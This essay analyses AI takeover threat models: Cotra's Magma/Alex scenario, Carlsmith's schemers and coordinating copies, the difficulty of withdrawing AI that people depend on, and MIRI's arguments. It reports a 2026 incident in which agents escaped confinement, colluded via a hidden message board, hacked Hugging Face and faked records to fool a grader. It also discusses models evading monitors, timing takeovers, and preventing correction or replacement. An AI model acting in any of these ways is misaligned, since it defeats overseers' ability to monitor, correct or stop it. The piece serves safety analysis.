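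The effect comes partly from a lower F, which raises the threshold, and partly from which acts Magma punishes. Suppose Alex tries to evade monitoring 200 times during training. Half of the attempts are reckless, with a 30% chance of escaping notice, and half are careful, with a 90% chance. On average Magma catches 70 of the reckless attempts and 10 of the careful ones, so training penalizes recklessness seven times as often as careful evasion. The other 90 careful attempts go unpunished and may even earn reward.

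This doesn't prove that Alex would learn patience. Eighty punished attempts might instead teach it a general aversion to evading monitoring, which would carry over to the cases that nobody caught. Children who are taught not to steal don't all grow up to steal only when they can get away with it. Cotra thinks gradient descent would favor the lesson that earns more reward, but the example shows only that Magma's data would fit both.

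A patient model would also not necessarily attempt a takeover as soon as p passed the threshold, because it could wait for better odds. Suppose that F is 0, C is 0.8 and p is 85%, so an attempt pays. If Alex expects p to be 95% in a year, with a 10% chance that Magma will replace it first and leave it with the payoff for compliance, then waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935

Waiting is worth more than the 0.85 Alex can expect by acting now. If the chance of replacement were 80%, though, waiting would be worth only 0.83, and Alex would do better to act at once. Replacing models often might therefore provoke earlier attempts to seize control, which would be more likely to fail and would give people a clearer warning.

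Raising the threshold still helps Magma somewhat because it delays the attempt, and the company could use that time to develop better methods. But Cotra objects to treating the resulting calm as evidence of safety.

### The end of the episode

Training pushes Alex to maximise the sum of its rewards up to the end of an episode, while the payoff from a takeover is supposed to last forever. If Alex has learned to maximise exactly that sum, anything that happens after the episode has no value to it.

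Suppose that Alex can earn at most 1 unit of reward a month and gets 0.8 by complying. A takeover takes k months, during which it earns nothing, and there are n months left in the episode. If it succeeds, it earns 1 a month for the rest of the episode, and if it fails, it earns nothing more. The attempt pays only if

p > 0.8·n ÷ (n − k)

If a takeover takes one month and 100 months remain, it needs more than an 81% chance of success to give Alex a higher expected reward than complying. That threshold rises to 89% when ten months remain and 96% when six remain. With five months or less to go, complying earns at least as much even if the takeover is certain to succeed. The rise would be much smaller if Alex could prepare for the takeover while still earning its usual reward.

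The discount factor γ also limits how far ahead Alex plans. Even if success is certain and the episode never ends, a takeover that takes k timesteps earns more reward than complying only if γ^k is greater than 0.8. With γ at 0.999, the takeover could take at most 223 timesteps, which in Cotra's simplified picture means 223 keystrokes or mouse movements. But Magma could not train Alex to be a scientist with that discount factor. Planning over a research episode of millions of timesteps would require a γ extremely close to 1, which would also give Alex a long enough horizon to plan a takeover.

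Carlsmith calls the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments. He expects most takeover plans to need a fair amount of patience. Companies will want AI systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, which gives those systems reason to care about that year, but they won't necessarily care about the whole future.

Magma might accidentally lengthen Alex's horizon. If it corrects old rewards whenever it uncovers misbehaviour, no reward is final when the episode ends. A model that aims for a high final recorded reward then has reason to prevent later corrections, perhaps for as long as the record exists.

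Alex might also have aims from the start that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes models that value reward on the episode for its own sake from those it calls "schemers", which seek reward as a means to power. A schemer has goals it can pursue only later. It expects that scoring badly will leave it or other AIs with similar values with less power, so it plays the training game to protect its future influence. Such a model would give full weight to the permanent payoff. But this reply needs an explanation of why training that scores only what happens within an episode would produce goals that extend beyond it. Cotra's comparison with evolution makes it plausible that Alex would have unintended aims, but not that those aims would be long-term.

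### Whether reward is the aim

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the three readings of reward more directly. In the kind of reinforcement learning it discusses, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting and picking up rubbish, which don't involve thinking about the button. The robot might later work out what the button does, but it would have no reason to seize it, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button and leave the rubbish uncollected.

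Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. And if the trainer gives reward only when the robot reaches a goal, training selects for reaching the goal as much as for reward.

This objection is strong against the first two readings, in which Alex pursues the record or the act of scoring for its own sake, but weaker against the rest of Cotra's argument. A footnote in Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped it, as saying that the AI would probably still want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, and it closely resembles Cotra's argument about the alien species. The robot's T would come from a future full of tidy rooms,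 and its C from the tidying it could expect to do if people could still retrain it. Nobody can say how far apart T and C are without knowing what the model has learned to value and how much of that its trainers are likely to change.

Alex also differs from the robot in ways that make reward-seeking more likely. Turner notes that training on a broad set of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because these would help with both mazes and sonnets, while most other habits help with only one kind of task. He adds that he had not analysed reinforcement learning on language models. A language model has read about reward before this training starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen.

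### Whether the copies act as one

So far the formula has treated the copies as a single agent with one set of payoffs. Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) counts copies as one agent if they share an origin and pursue the same outcomes in the world, but not if each copy cares about what happens to itself. A selfish person and their clone would therefore count as two agents, however similar they are.

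If each copy of Alex cares only about its own reward, a takeover depends on whether the others join in. Suppose an attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of success. Five groups of copies have to take part, each with a 95% chance of joining, and if all five join, the attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding. If the groups decide independently, the overall chance is 0.95^6, or about 74%, which is too low. If they always make the same decision, it is 0.95^2, or about 90%, which is high enough. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. They also might not compete for reward afterward, because whoever controlled the records could enter the maximum reward for every copy.

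Carlsmith's essay is about the claim that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". He ties this to the first time that AI systems have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage:

- *Unilateral.* One AI agent could take over without help from any other.
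- *Coordination.* A group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- *Short-term correlation.* People would lose power if a number of agents all grabbed for it within a short period, even without coordinating.
- *Long-term correlation.* The same would happen if the agents did this over a longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent, so that none gains a unilateral advantage. But they may need other AI systems for this, such as one that defends networks against a superhuman hacker, and those systems might then be able to take over together. Cutting off communication between them could prevent coordination, but they might still make their attempts around the same time, because a war or natural disaster could improve the odds for many agents at once, or one agent's open rebellion could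 prompt others to join. People have a better chance of resisting if the attempts come six months apart than if they come within days.

The copies of Alex could have a unilateral advantage if they share a goal for the world, or a coordination advantage if each pursues its own interests. Correlated behavior is also a greater danger with a million copies of one model than with a million different models, so the risk depends on how companies deploy AI as well as how much they deploy.

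Carlsmith acknowledges that there may be no single moment that separates safe systems from dangerous ones, because an attempt succeeds with some probability and each new system may have a better chance than the last. He also points out that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, including takeover attempts that they catch. The first crewed Moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough beforehand in less dangerous conditions, and for AI, much depends on whether such conditions exist. Magma could use the lab to study smaller offences, such as resisting shutdown or copying weights to an outside server, and the same formula applies to these. But each offence has its own T, F and p, so a model that never tried to copy itself might only have judged that particular offence not worth the risk.

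## Why dependence makes the model hard to withdraw

Cotra's footnote on the downside of shutting Alex down is about falling behind competitors. A company that relies on Alex would also lose the work Alex does, and Cotra's later writing on automation offers a way to estimate that loss.

### Understanding, correcting and doing without

People depend on an AI system when they can no longer do without it, whether or not they can still understand and correct it. A farmer may know how a combine harvester works and be able to repair it, but have no other way to bring in the harvest. A company may be able to drop its chatbot without anyone minding, even if it has no idea how the chatbot arrives at its answers.

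Dependence on a system is much more dangerous when people can't correct it, because their only remedy is then to withdraw it, and dependence makes that hard. Dependence on a harvester, by comparison, is fairly harmless because the driver can steer it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to AI does not in itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They call disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way of restoring people's influence remains. By that standard, a company that could return to human labour within two years, at ruinous expense, is dependent but not permanently disempowered.

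### Why the loss comes after deployment

Cotra places the loss of control after deployment. The heading of her account of the lab begins "While humans are in control", and in a later heading she writes that deploying Alex "would lead to a rapid loss of human control". Her assumption that engineers can easily shut Alex down or revert it applies only to the lab phase, and she allows that Magma might be unable to stop the copies from gaining power after deployment.

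The scenario assumes that a model in a lab is easy to stop, so it can't show that this is true. The assumption is plausible because, until deployment, Alex runs only on Magma's servers and nobody outside the company relies on its work.

Magma might also lack the will to stop. Cotra imagines models that could help to eliminate diseases, cut carbon emissions and negotiate nuclear disarmament. Any company or country that held back could fall behind economically or militarily, and faster research would leave less time for every decision. She thinks people might need unmistakable evidence of danger before they would refuse to deploy such models, and might never get it. If researchers train out the faults they find and don't see them again, the models may have become safe or may have learned to anticipate the tests, so optimists and pessimists could cite the same results for years. Arguing for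 waiting would be even harder once people were enjoying the benefits.

The footnote on shutdown says that unless Magma has a very large lead, holding Alex back indefinitely will probably just mean that someone else deploys a similar and perhaps more dangerous system. Magma would face this problem even before launch, when nobody yet depended on Alex.

The strength of this reason to keep Alex running depends on what the competitor would do if Magma withdrew Alex. Suppose Alex has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the competitor's system has an 8% chance, and the competitor is 90% likely to deploy its system if Magma withdraws Alex.

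- *Magma's presence keeps the competitor out.* The risk is 5% if Magma stays and 0.9 × 8%, or 7.2%, if it withdraws. Withdrawing makes the world more dangerous.
- *The competitor is as likely to deploy either way.* If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.928, or about 11.8%, if Magma stays. It falls to 7.2% if Magma withdraws.

The footnote's argument is therefore much stronger if only one company can occupy the market. When several companies sell similar models, as they do in 2026, a company that withdraws its model removes a source of danger but still loses its business. An agreement binding all of them could keep each from losing customers to the others.

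### Removing the people or removing the AIs

In 2026 Cotra, who by then worked at METR, proposed a way to compare how much a sector relies on people with how much it relies on machines. Her post *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, asks how far output would fall if every person in the sector stopped working, and how far it would fall if all the AI systems were gone. In every major sector so far, removing the people has meant losing 100% of output, because ploughs and harvesters don't run farms by themselves. She defines three milestones:

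- *Adequacy.* Machines can produce something on their own, so removing the people cuts output by less than 100%, though perhaps only slightly less.
- *Parity.* Removing the AIs slows the sector more than removing the people does.
- *Supremacy.* Removing the people increases output. Chess has reached this point, since anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would use computers alone.

The share of output lost without people and the share lost without machines can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra guesses that farm yields would drop by well over 90% without modern machinery, even though the machinery produces nothing without people.

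To see how this works, suppose a sector's output is 100. Let h be what people could produce alone, a what the AIs could produce alone, and j the extra output from working together. Then

h + a + j = 100

loss without people = h + j

loss without AIs = a + j

Adequacy means that a is above zero. Parity means that a is greater than h, however large j is. Supremacy requires h + j to be negative, so people must get in the machines' way by more than they contribute. The figures below are invented, though the farm is in line with Cotra's guess:

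| Sector | h | a | j | Loss without people | Loss without AIs or machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised farm | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100% | 95% |
| Just past adequacy | 40 | 2 | 58 | 98% | 60% |
| Just past parity | 10 | 12 | 78 | 88% | 90% |
| Nearly full automation | 5 | 76 | 19 | 24% | 95% |
| Supremacy | 5 | 103 | −8 | 3% gain | 95% |

The last column measures dependence, which is already 95% for the farm even though the farm has reached none of the milestones. The milestones concern how much the machines still need people, so a sector can become almost wholly dependent on machines that can do nothing by themselves.

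A sector can also reach parity without any improvement in AI. Suppose a stays at 12 while people get out of practice and h falls from 40 to 10. The sector has then passed parity because its people can no longer manage as well alone. The experiments in which developers learned less when AI helped them suggest how this decline might begin.

### When AI research might reach parity

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. In Planned Obsolescence she judges that AI research has probably not reached adequacy. She thinks that if agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still push the field forward a little over several years. It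 will be hard to tell when adequacy arrives, since no company would bother to hand its research to systems that could only just do it.

She expects research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. At parity, millions of AI researchers would in effect be working on the problem instead of thousands of people. She thinks supremacy could follow within another year.

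Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering and AI forecasts, gives her median dates alongside its author's:

| Milestone | Cotra's median | Redwood author's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research parity | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| AI production parity | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |

The production milestone in the Redwood forecast is more demanding because it also includes winning wars. The gaps between these dates don't estimate how long the second step will take, because the difference between two medians overstates the median wait between them when delays have a small chance of being very long. For example, the forecast's medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts in every field are about 3.5 years apart, but the median wait between the two is about 1.75 years.

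Redwood Research also describes parity as the point at which a company would be better off firing all its employees than going back to the AI of 2020. This is closer to a real withdrawal, because a company that gives up a model usually falls back on an older one. It then loses only the difference between the two models, which may be small. Alex is an exception, because in Cotra's simplified scenario Magma has no comparable earlier model. In the more gradual development that she thought more likely, Magma would have good predecessors to return to. But if it had trained them in the same way, they might have the same hidden disposition, in which case returning to them would not remove the danger.

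*Full automation of AI research* is stricter than parity. Cotra's definition is that if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits that the number is fairly arbitrary. Around the start of 2026 she gave these probabilities in Planned Obsolescence for the end of the year:

- full automation of AI research: 10%
- an AI population that could sustain itself without people: 2.5%
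- unrecoverable loss of control: 0.5%

By unrecoverable loss of control she means that a population of AI systems is operating outside anyone's control and could withstand even a highly coordinated US military effort to destroy it or regain control of it. She thinks this would most likely happen through full automation followed by very rapid progress. Her figures imply at most a 5% chance of losing control by the end of the year if full automation arrived by then, since 0.5 is 5% of 10. She evidently didn't think control would be lost as soon as full automation arrived.

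The share of research that AI does does not measure how much a developer depends on it. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August. Without Claude, Anthropic would lose well under a quarter of its research if staff could easily take over the work, but it could lose much more if the rest of the research depended on Claude's part.

### AI systems that still need people

Cotra's most demanding milestone is a *self-sufficient AI population*, which Planned Obsolescence defines as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. The systems would have to repair buildings and power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. They would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran out and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

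Even AI systems that were able to run power stations might not have the robots to take over in time if people still built and maintained the stations. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population of AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

People may come to depend on AI systems long before those systems can operate without people. During that interval, either side could do serious harm by ceasing to cooperate. AI systems that aimed to keep running would have a reason to keep people alive and working, but not necessarily in charge. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for important physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. People could therefore lose control well before AI systems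 became self-sufficient enough to survive human extinction.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects the interval to be much longer. In a discussion with Cotra for the magazine *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee argues mainly from experience with robots. Six years earlier he had written about Starship's delivery robots, which carried lunches around a university campus and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots would have to match the human hand, be cheap, and run for years without constant repair. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype exists to produce between 100 million and a billion of them. He thinks companies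 will usually prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, and will pay a person to do the rest.

Cotra agrees that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but suspects their AI limits them more than their hardware does. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quite quickly. She also thinks self-sufficiency might come from tiny machines based on biology instead of robots. Lee's evidence is strongest on how slowly physical products spread, and weaker on what AI systems far more capable than people might invent.

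Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone. Cotra asked about an AI population that relied on people only for unskilled physical work, which they would do wearing head cameras and following the AI's directions through earpieces. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He expects it to need tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be at each remote mine and telephone pole to do what the robots can't.

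Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and wants researchers to track how that number changes. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to keep the AIs running. While it remains in the tens of millions, people could stop the AIs by refusing to work, provided they could live without what the AIs supply.

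Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' experience. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could learn by trial and error. If she is right, the unwritten knowledge that delays self-sufficient AI could make people more dependent on AI systems once they acquire it. A factory whose AI systems had learned the work after its engineers left would lose that knowledge when it switched them off.

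### The power to switch off and the means to carry on

A government may have the legal authority to order a shutdown but no way to keep hospitals and payment systems running without the model. Proposals for stopping AI have to provide both the authority and a way to keep these services running.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly about how to stop dangerous AI work. It proposes an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure the world would need to do this on demand. Governments would have to be able to monitor specialised AI chips, evaluate AI projects and enforce restrictions on them. The team hopes this would lead to a *Halt*, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field could justifiably be confident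 of avoiding catastrophe. The necessary research might take decades.

An international Halt would address the problem in Cotra's footnote, because a competitor would not take the place of a company that stopped. The team argues that even people who see no need for a Halt should want the world to be able to carry one out. Its agenda says the disadvantages of a Halt include delaying the benefits of AI and being difficult to implement.

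A country that halts AI before adopting it forgoes benefits it has never had, such as a medicine or a cheaper service, while a country that halts it later may lose services people have arranged their lives around. A halt limited to frontier systems could reduce this loss by leaving older systems running, but only if they could still provide those services.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the capacity to prevent a failure separately from the capacity to recover from one, though they note that the same institutions may support both. Preparing for recovery also has to begin before anything fails. A company could prepare by keeping older software working and having staff practise doing the job without AI.

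Suppose that a company's output drops to 40% of normal when it withdraws its AI systems, then climbs steadily back over ten months. The shortfall averages 30%, so the company loses three months' output. With practised staff and a working backup, output might drop only to 80% and recover in two months, a loss of 0.2 months' output. The backup saves 2.8 months' output if the company ever needs it. If maintaining it takes 1% of output, that is 1.2 months' output over ten years. On average, the backup saves more output than it takes only if the chance of a withdrawal in that decade is above 43%.

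A company that thought withdrawal unlikely would let its backup lapse, even if its customers stood to lose far more than it did. Regulators could require a backup, as they might require a hospital to keep a generator, but they would need to test it with more than a brief interruption. An hour's outage measures the initial drop in output only roughly, because people may postpone their work until the system returns. It gives little evidence of how long recovery would take without the system, or whether anybody still knows how to do the job.

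### Pauses and withdrawals in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026, and the immediate downside was delay. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned frontier training run until 28 August.

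OpenAI went further in September, when it announced a pause in other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the decision to an agent that had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so it accepted a delay of unknown length.

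OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI gave up any revenue from the release, but it did not have to take away a model that customers were already using.

These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the racing assumption, because OpenAI stopped work in response to warning signs even though it had commercial reasons to continue. They are much weaker evidence about dependence, because a company can shelve an unreleased model while its customers keep using the previous one. Magma would have to withdraw copies that were already doing much of its work.

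The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days came closer to that situation because Anthropic had already released the model. But users could still switch to other companies' models or older versions of Claude. Such an interruption tests how well users can manage without one model for a few weeks, which is much easier than managing without any AI.

OpenAI's September pause could provide a better measurement. Its researchers had been using more than three agent-workdays for every workday of their own, and the announcement covered tool use as well as training. If the pause applied to those agents, the slowdown in OpenAI's research would give a direct estimate of the loss from removing its most capable models. That estimate would understate the loss from removing AI altogether if the researchers could use older models instead.

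## Whether control could be lost before mass deployment

Cotra assumes that Magma can shut Alex down, or go back to an older version, at any moment until it deploys the copies. If that is wrong, people could lose control earlier than her argument suggests. This could happen in three ways:

- *Training decides the outcome.* Training has already given Alex the disposition to seize control, and deployment only provides the opportunity.
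- *Alex gets out early.* It escapes from Magma's servers, or misleads Magma about something vital, while training is still under way.
- *Internal use is enough.* Copies that work only for Magma take control without any public release.

Losing control here means mainly that people can no longer stop the AI systems. They may stop understanding them much sooner.

### Training as the cause, deployment as the occasion

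In Magma's case, Alex's training would cause the loss of control, and deployment would trigger it. Magma's last easy chance to prevent it would come before it decides to deploy, through whatever checks it makes on Alex.

Cotra would accept most of this comparison, since what worries her about the lab is what Alex learns there, not what it does there.

But deployment still matters. Let m be the probability that training gives Alex the disposition to seize control when it can, d the probability that Magma discovers and corrects this before deployment, and u the probability that deployment then gives Alex an opportunity that succeeds. The risk is

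m × (1 − d) × u

If m is 50%, d is 20% and u is 50%, the risk is 20%. Magma could halve it by halving m or u, or by raising d to 60%. Calling training the real cause doesn't help Magma work out which would be easiest, but it does show why the decision to deploy is so important, because corrections become harder once the copies are doing work that nobody can follow.

Deployment can also create the disposition, because Magma keeps training Alex on the copies' results. In the example, Alex has a 40% chance of being dangerous at launch. If later training has a 10% chance of making a harmless Alex dangerous, the chance that Alex is dangerous rises to 46%, and the overall risk rises from 20% to 23%. Alex probably learns slowly from crude rewards such as daily profit, so the effect might be small at first. It could grow if the copies trained their own successors.

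### Escaping or misleading the makers during training

To train Alex as a scientist, Magma has to let it run code, install software and train other models, and Alex might escape through any of the systems it uses for this work. Whether Alex stays confined during the lab phase therefore depends on how well Magma has secured those systems.

Whether Magma could stop Alex after an escape depends on the kind of escape. If Alex reaches the internet while still running on Magma's chips, Magma can switch it off. If Alex gets a copy of itself running on somebody else's computers, switching off Magma's chips won't stop the copy. Alex might also stay on Magma's chips and interfere with Magma's monitoring, in which case Magma could still switch it off, but nobody would see a reason to.

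A patient model has a good reason not to try to escape early, because Magma is about to give it internet access and run a vast number of copies of it. Until then, it only has to mislead Magma about its intentions, which it already does by playing the training game. Early escapes would therefore come mostly from impatient models and reveal little about patient ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

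In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by asking an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data.

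Two METR researchers, including Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

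Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated grader would check how they got them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The trouble had started in training, two months earlier:

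| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage, and its repairs happen to wipe the agents' message board |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
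| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests |

This is strong evidence against the assumption that a model in the lab stays there. Confinement failed in May and again within days of the July repairs. The alert came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was.

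The tests also had many copies working at once with a route to the outside world, which Cotra's scenario introduces only at deployment. The copies cooperated more readily than a simple picture of reward-seekers would predict. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds, and some even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but the refusals did not stop the attack.

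### What the incident suggests about training

OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model. Attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the system had become more common during the run, and training had reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. OpenAI believes this began when agents generalised from other training that had taught them to work together.

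These findings fit the view that training causes the behaviour, which then appears in deployment or, in this case, in a test. But OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed, and the outside investigators could not check this because their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The behaviour also depended on the setting and the difficulty of the task. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The probability m is therefore not fixed by a model's weights alone. A company could miss nearly all of the behaviour if it tested its model only in the product's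 normal setting, or overestimate how often customers would encounter it if it tested only under extreme pressure.

### How far people stopped it

People did detect the breach and regain control. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts through security data, and removed the intruder before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI stopped the remaining tests in response to its own alert.

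By then, however, the main wave of the attack had passed. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply because the attack had produced little of use and because many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. A company can outlast agents with a limited running time, but it couldn't count on outlasting a hidden copy with no limit.

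Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* presents the incident as a failure of safeguards rather than a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. Good evidence supports this reading. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

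Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt whether better security alone will be enough as agents improve. The incident that led to OpenAI's September pause supports this view, since the agent that made the outside query got past a network filter after the company had begun strengthening its controls. But OpenAI noticed that agent and stopped the run, which is much better than 54 days of unrecognised activity.

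About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators reviewed contained records that agents had faked. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated grader, though they could not rule out subtler ones. An agent that put the same effort into deceiving people might have been much harder to catch. The incident is good evidence that companies can detect and stop agents that make little attempt to hide from them, which is easier than the task Cotra describes.

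Outsiders also do not know everything that happened. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the model's analysis as "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.

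### The argument that there is no safe interval

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubt that companies will have much time to learn from such failures. They argue that skilled people are far below the highest possible level of ability, so an AI that becomes competitive with people at a task tends to far surpass them soon afterwards. They also argue that many of the problems with *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, do not appear at "passively safe" levels of ability, where a system is too weak to do terrible damage whatever its goals. If a model went from passively safe to superintelligent during a single training run, Magma would have no safe period in which to test it, and the lab phase could be as dangerous as deployment.

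Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that even if AI ability grew slowly, people would still have to apply what they learned from harmless systems to dangerous ones and get it right the first time. He compares this to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, living safely with it while it is small doesn't prove that anyone can control it once it is strong enough to defeat the army.

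In one of his examples, 24 things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. Researchers see early signs of twelve and imagine another six, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise has an independent 20% chance of defeating the safety measures, the measures survive all six only 26% of the time. If the chance is 2%, they survive 89% of the time. The number of surprises matters less than how dangerous each one is, which the dragon comparison can't show.

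Critics of the position similarly argue that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although a great deal has changed. To show that safety measures will probably fail, MIRI has to say what about the change would make them fail. A strong answer is that the AI may be hiding its intentions until it can win, so people see no problem while they could still fix it. This is the same as Cotra's argument about the takeover threshold, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

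The speed of the change still affects the risk. In chess and Go, years passed between the first competent programs and those that no human could beat. If AI systems stayed near the level of human researchers for a similar period, people could study them and use them for safety work. One critic of MIRI's position estimated that three years at that level would make a takeover about a third as likely.

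The Hugging Face incident gives the critics some support. The agents were capable enough to break into another company, but people survived the failure and could investigate it. Milder forms of the same behaviour had appeared in training weeks earlier. Such a warning period helps only if companies act on it, however, and OpenAI didn't follow up in time on early signs it had in May.

### Copies that never leave the company

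*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, sets the decisive events inside a fictional AI developer called OpenBrain. The company uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. By September 2027 it is running about 300,000 copies of an unreleased model, Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. OpenBrain asks the copies to help make the next model, Agent-5, follow the company's rules, but they plan to make it serve Agent-4 instead.

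OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that something is wrong with Agent-4, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee keeps using Agent-4, its successor Agent-5 turns out to be loyal to it, and governments come to rely on AI systems that eventually kill humanity. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to older models and builds safer successors. The last good opportunity to keep control therefore comes before Agent-4 has any public users. But 300,000 copies are already doing most of OpenBrain's research by then, so this is mass deployment within a company. Because the scenario is fiction, it can show how control might be lost but not how likely that is.

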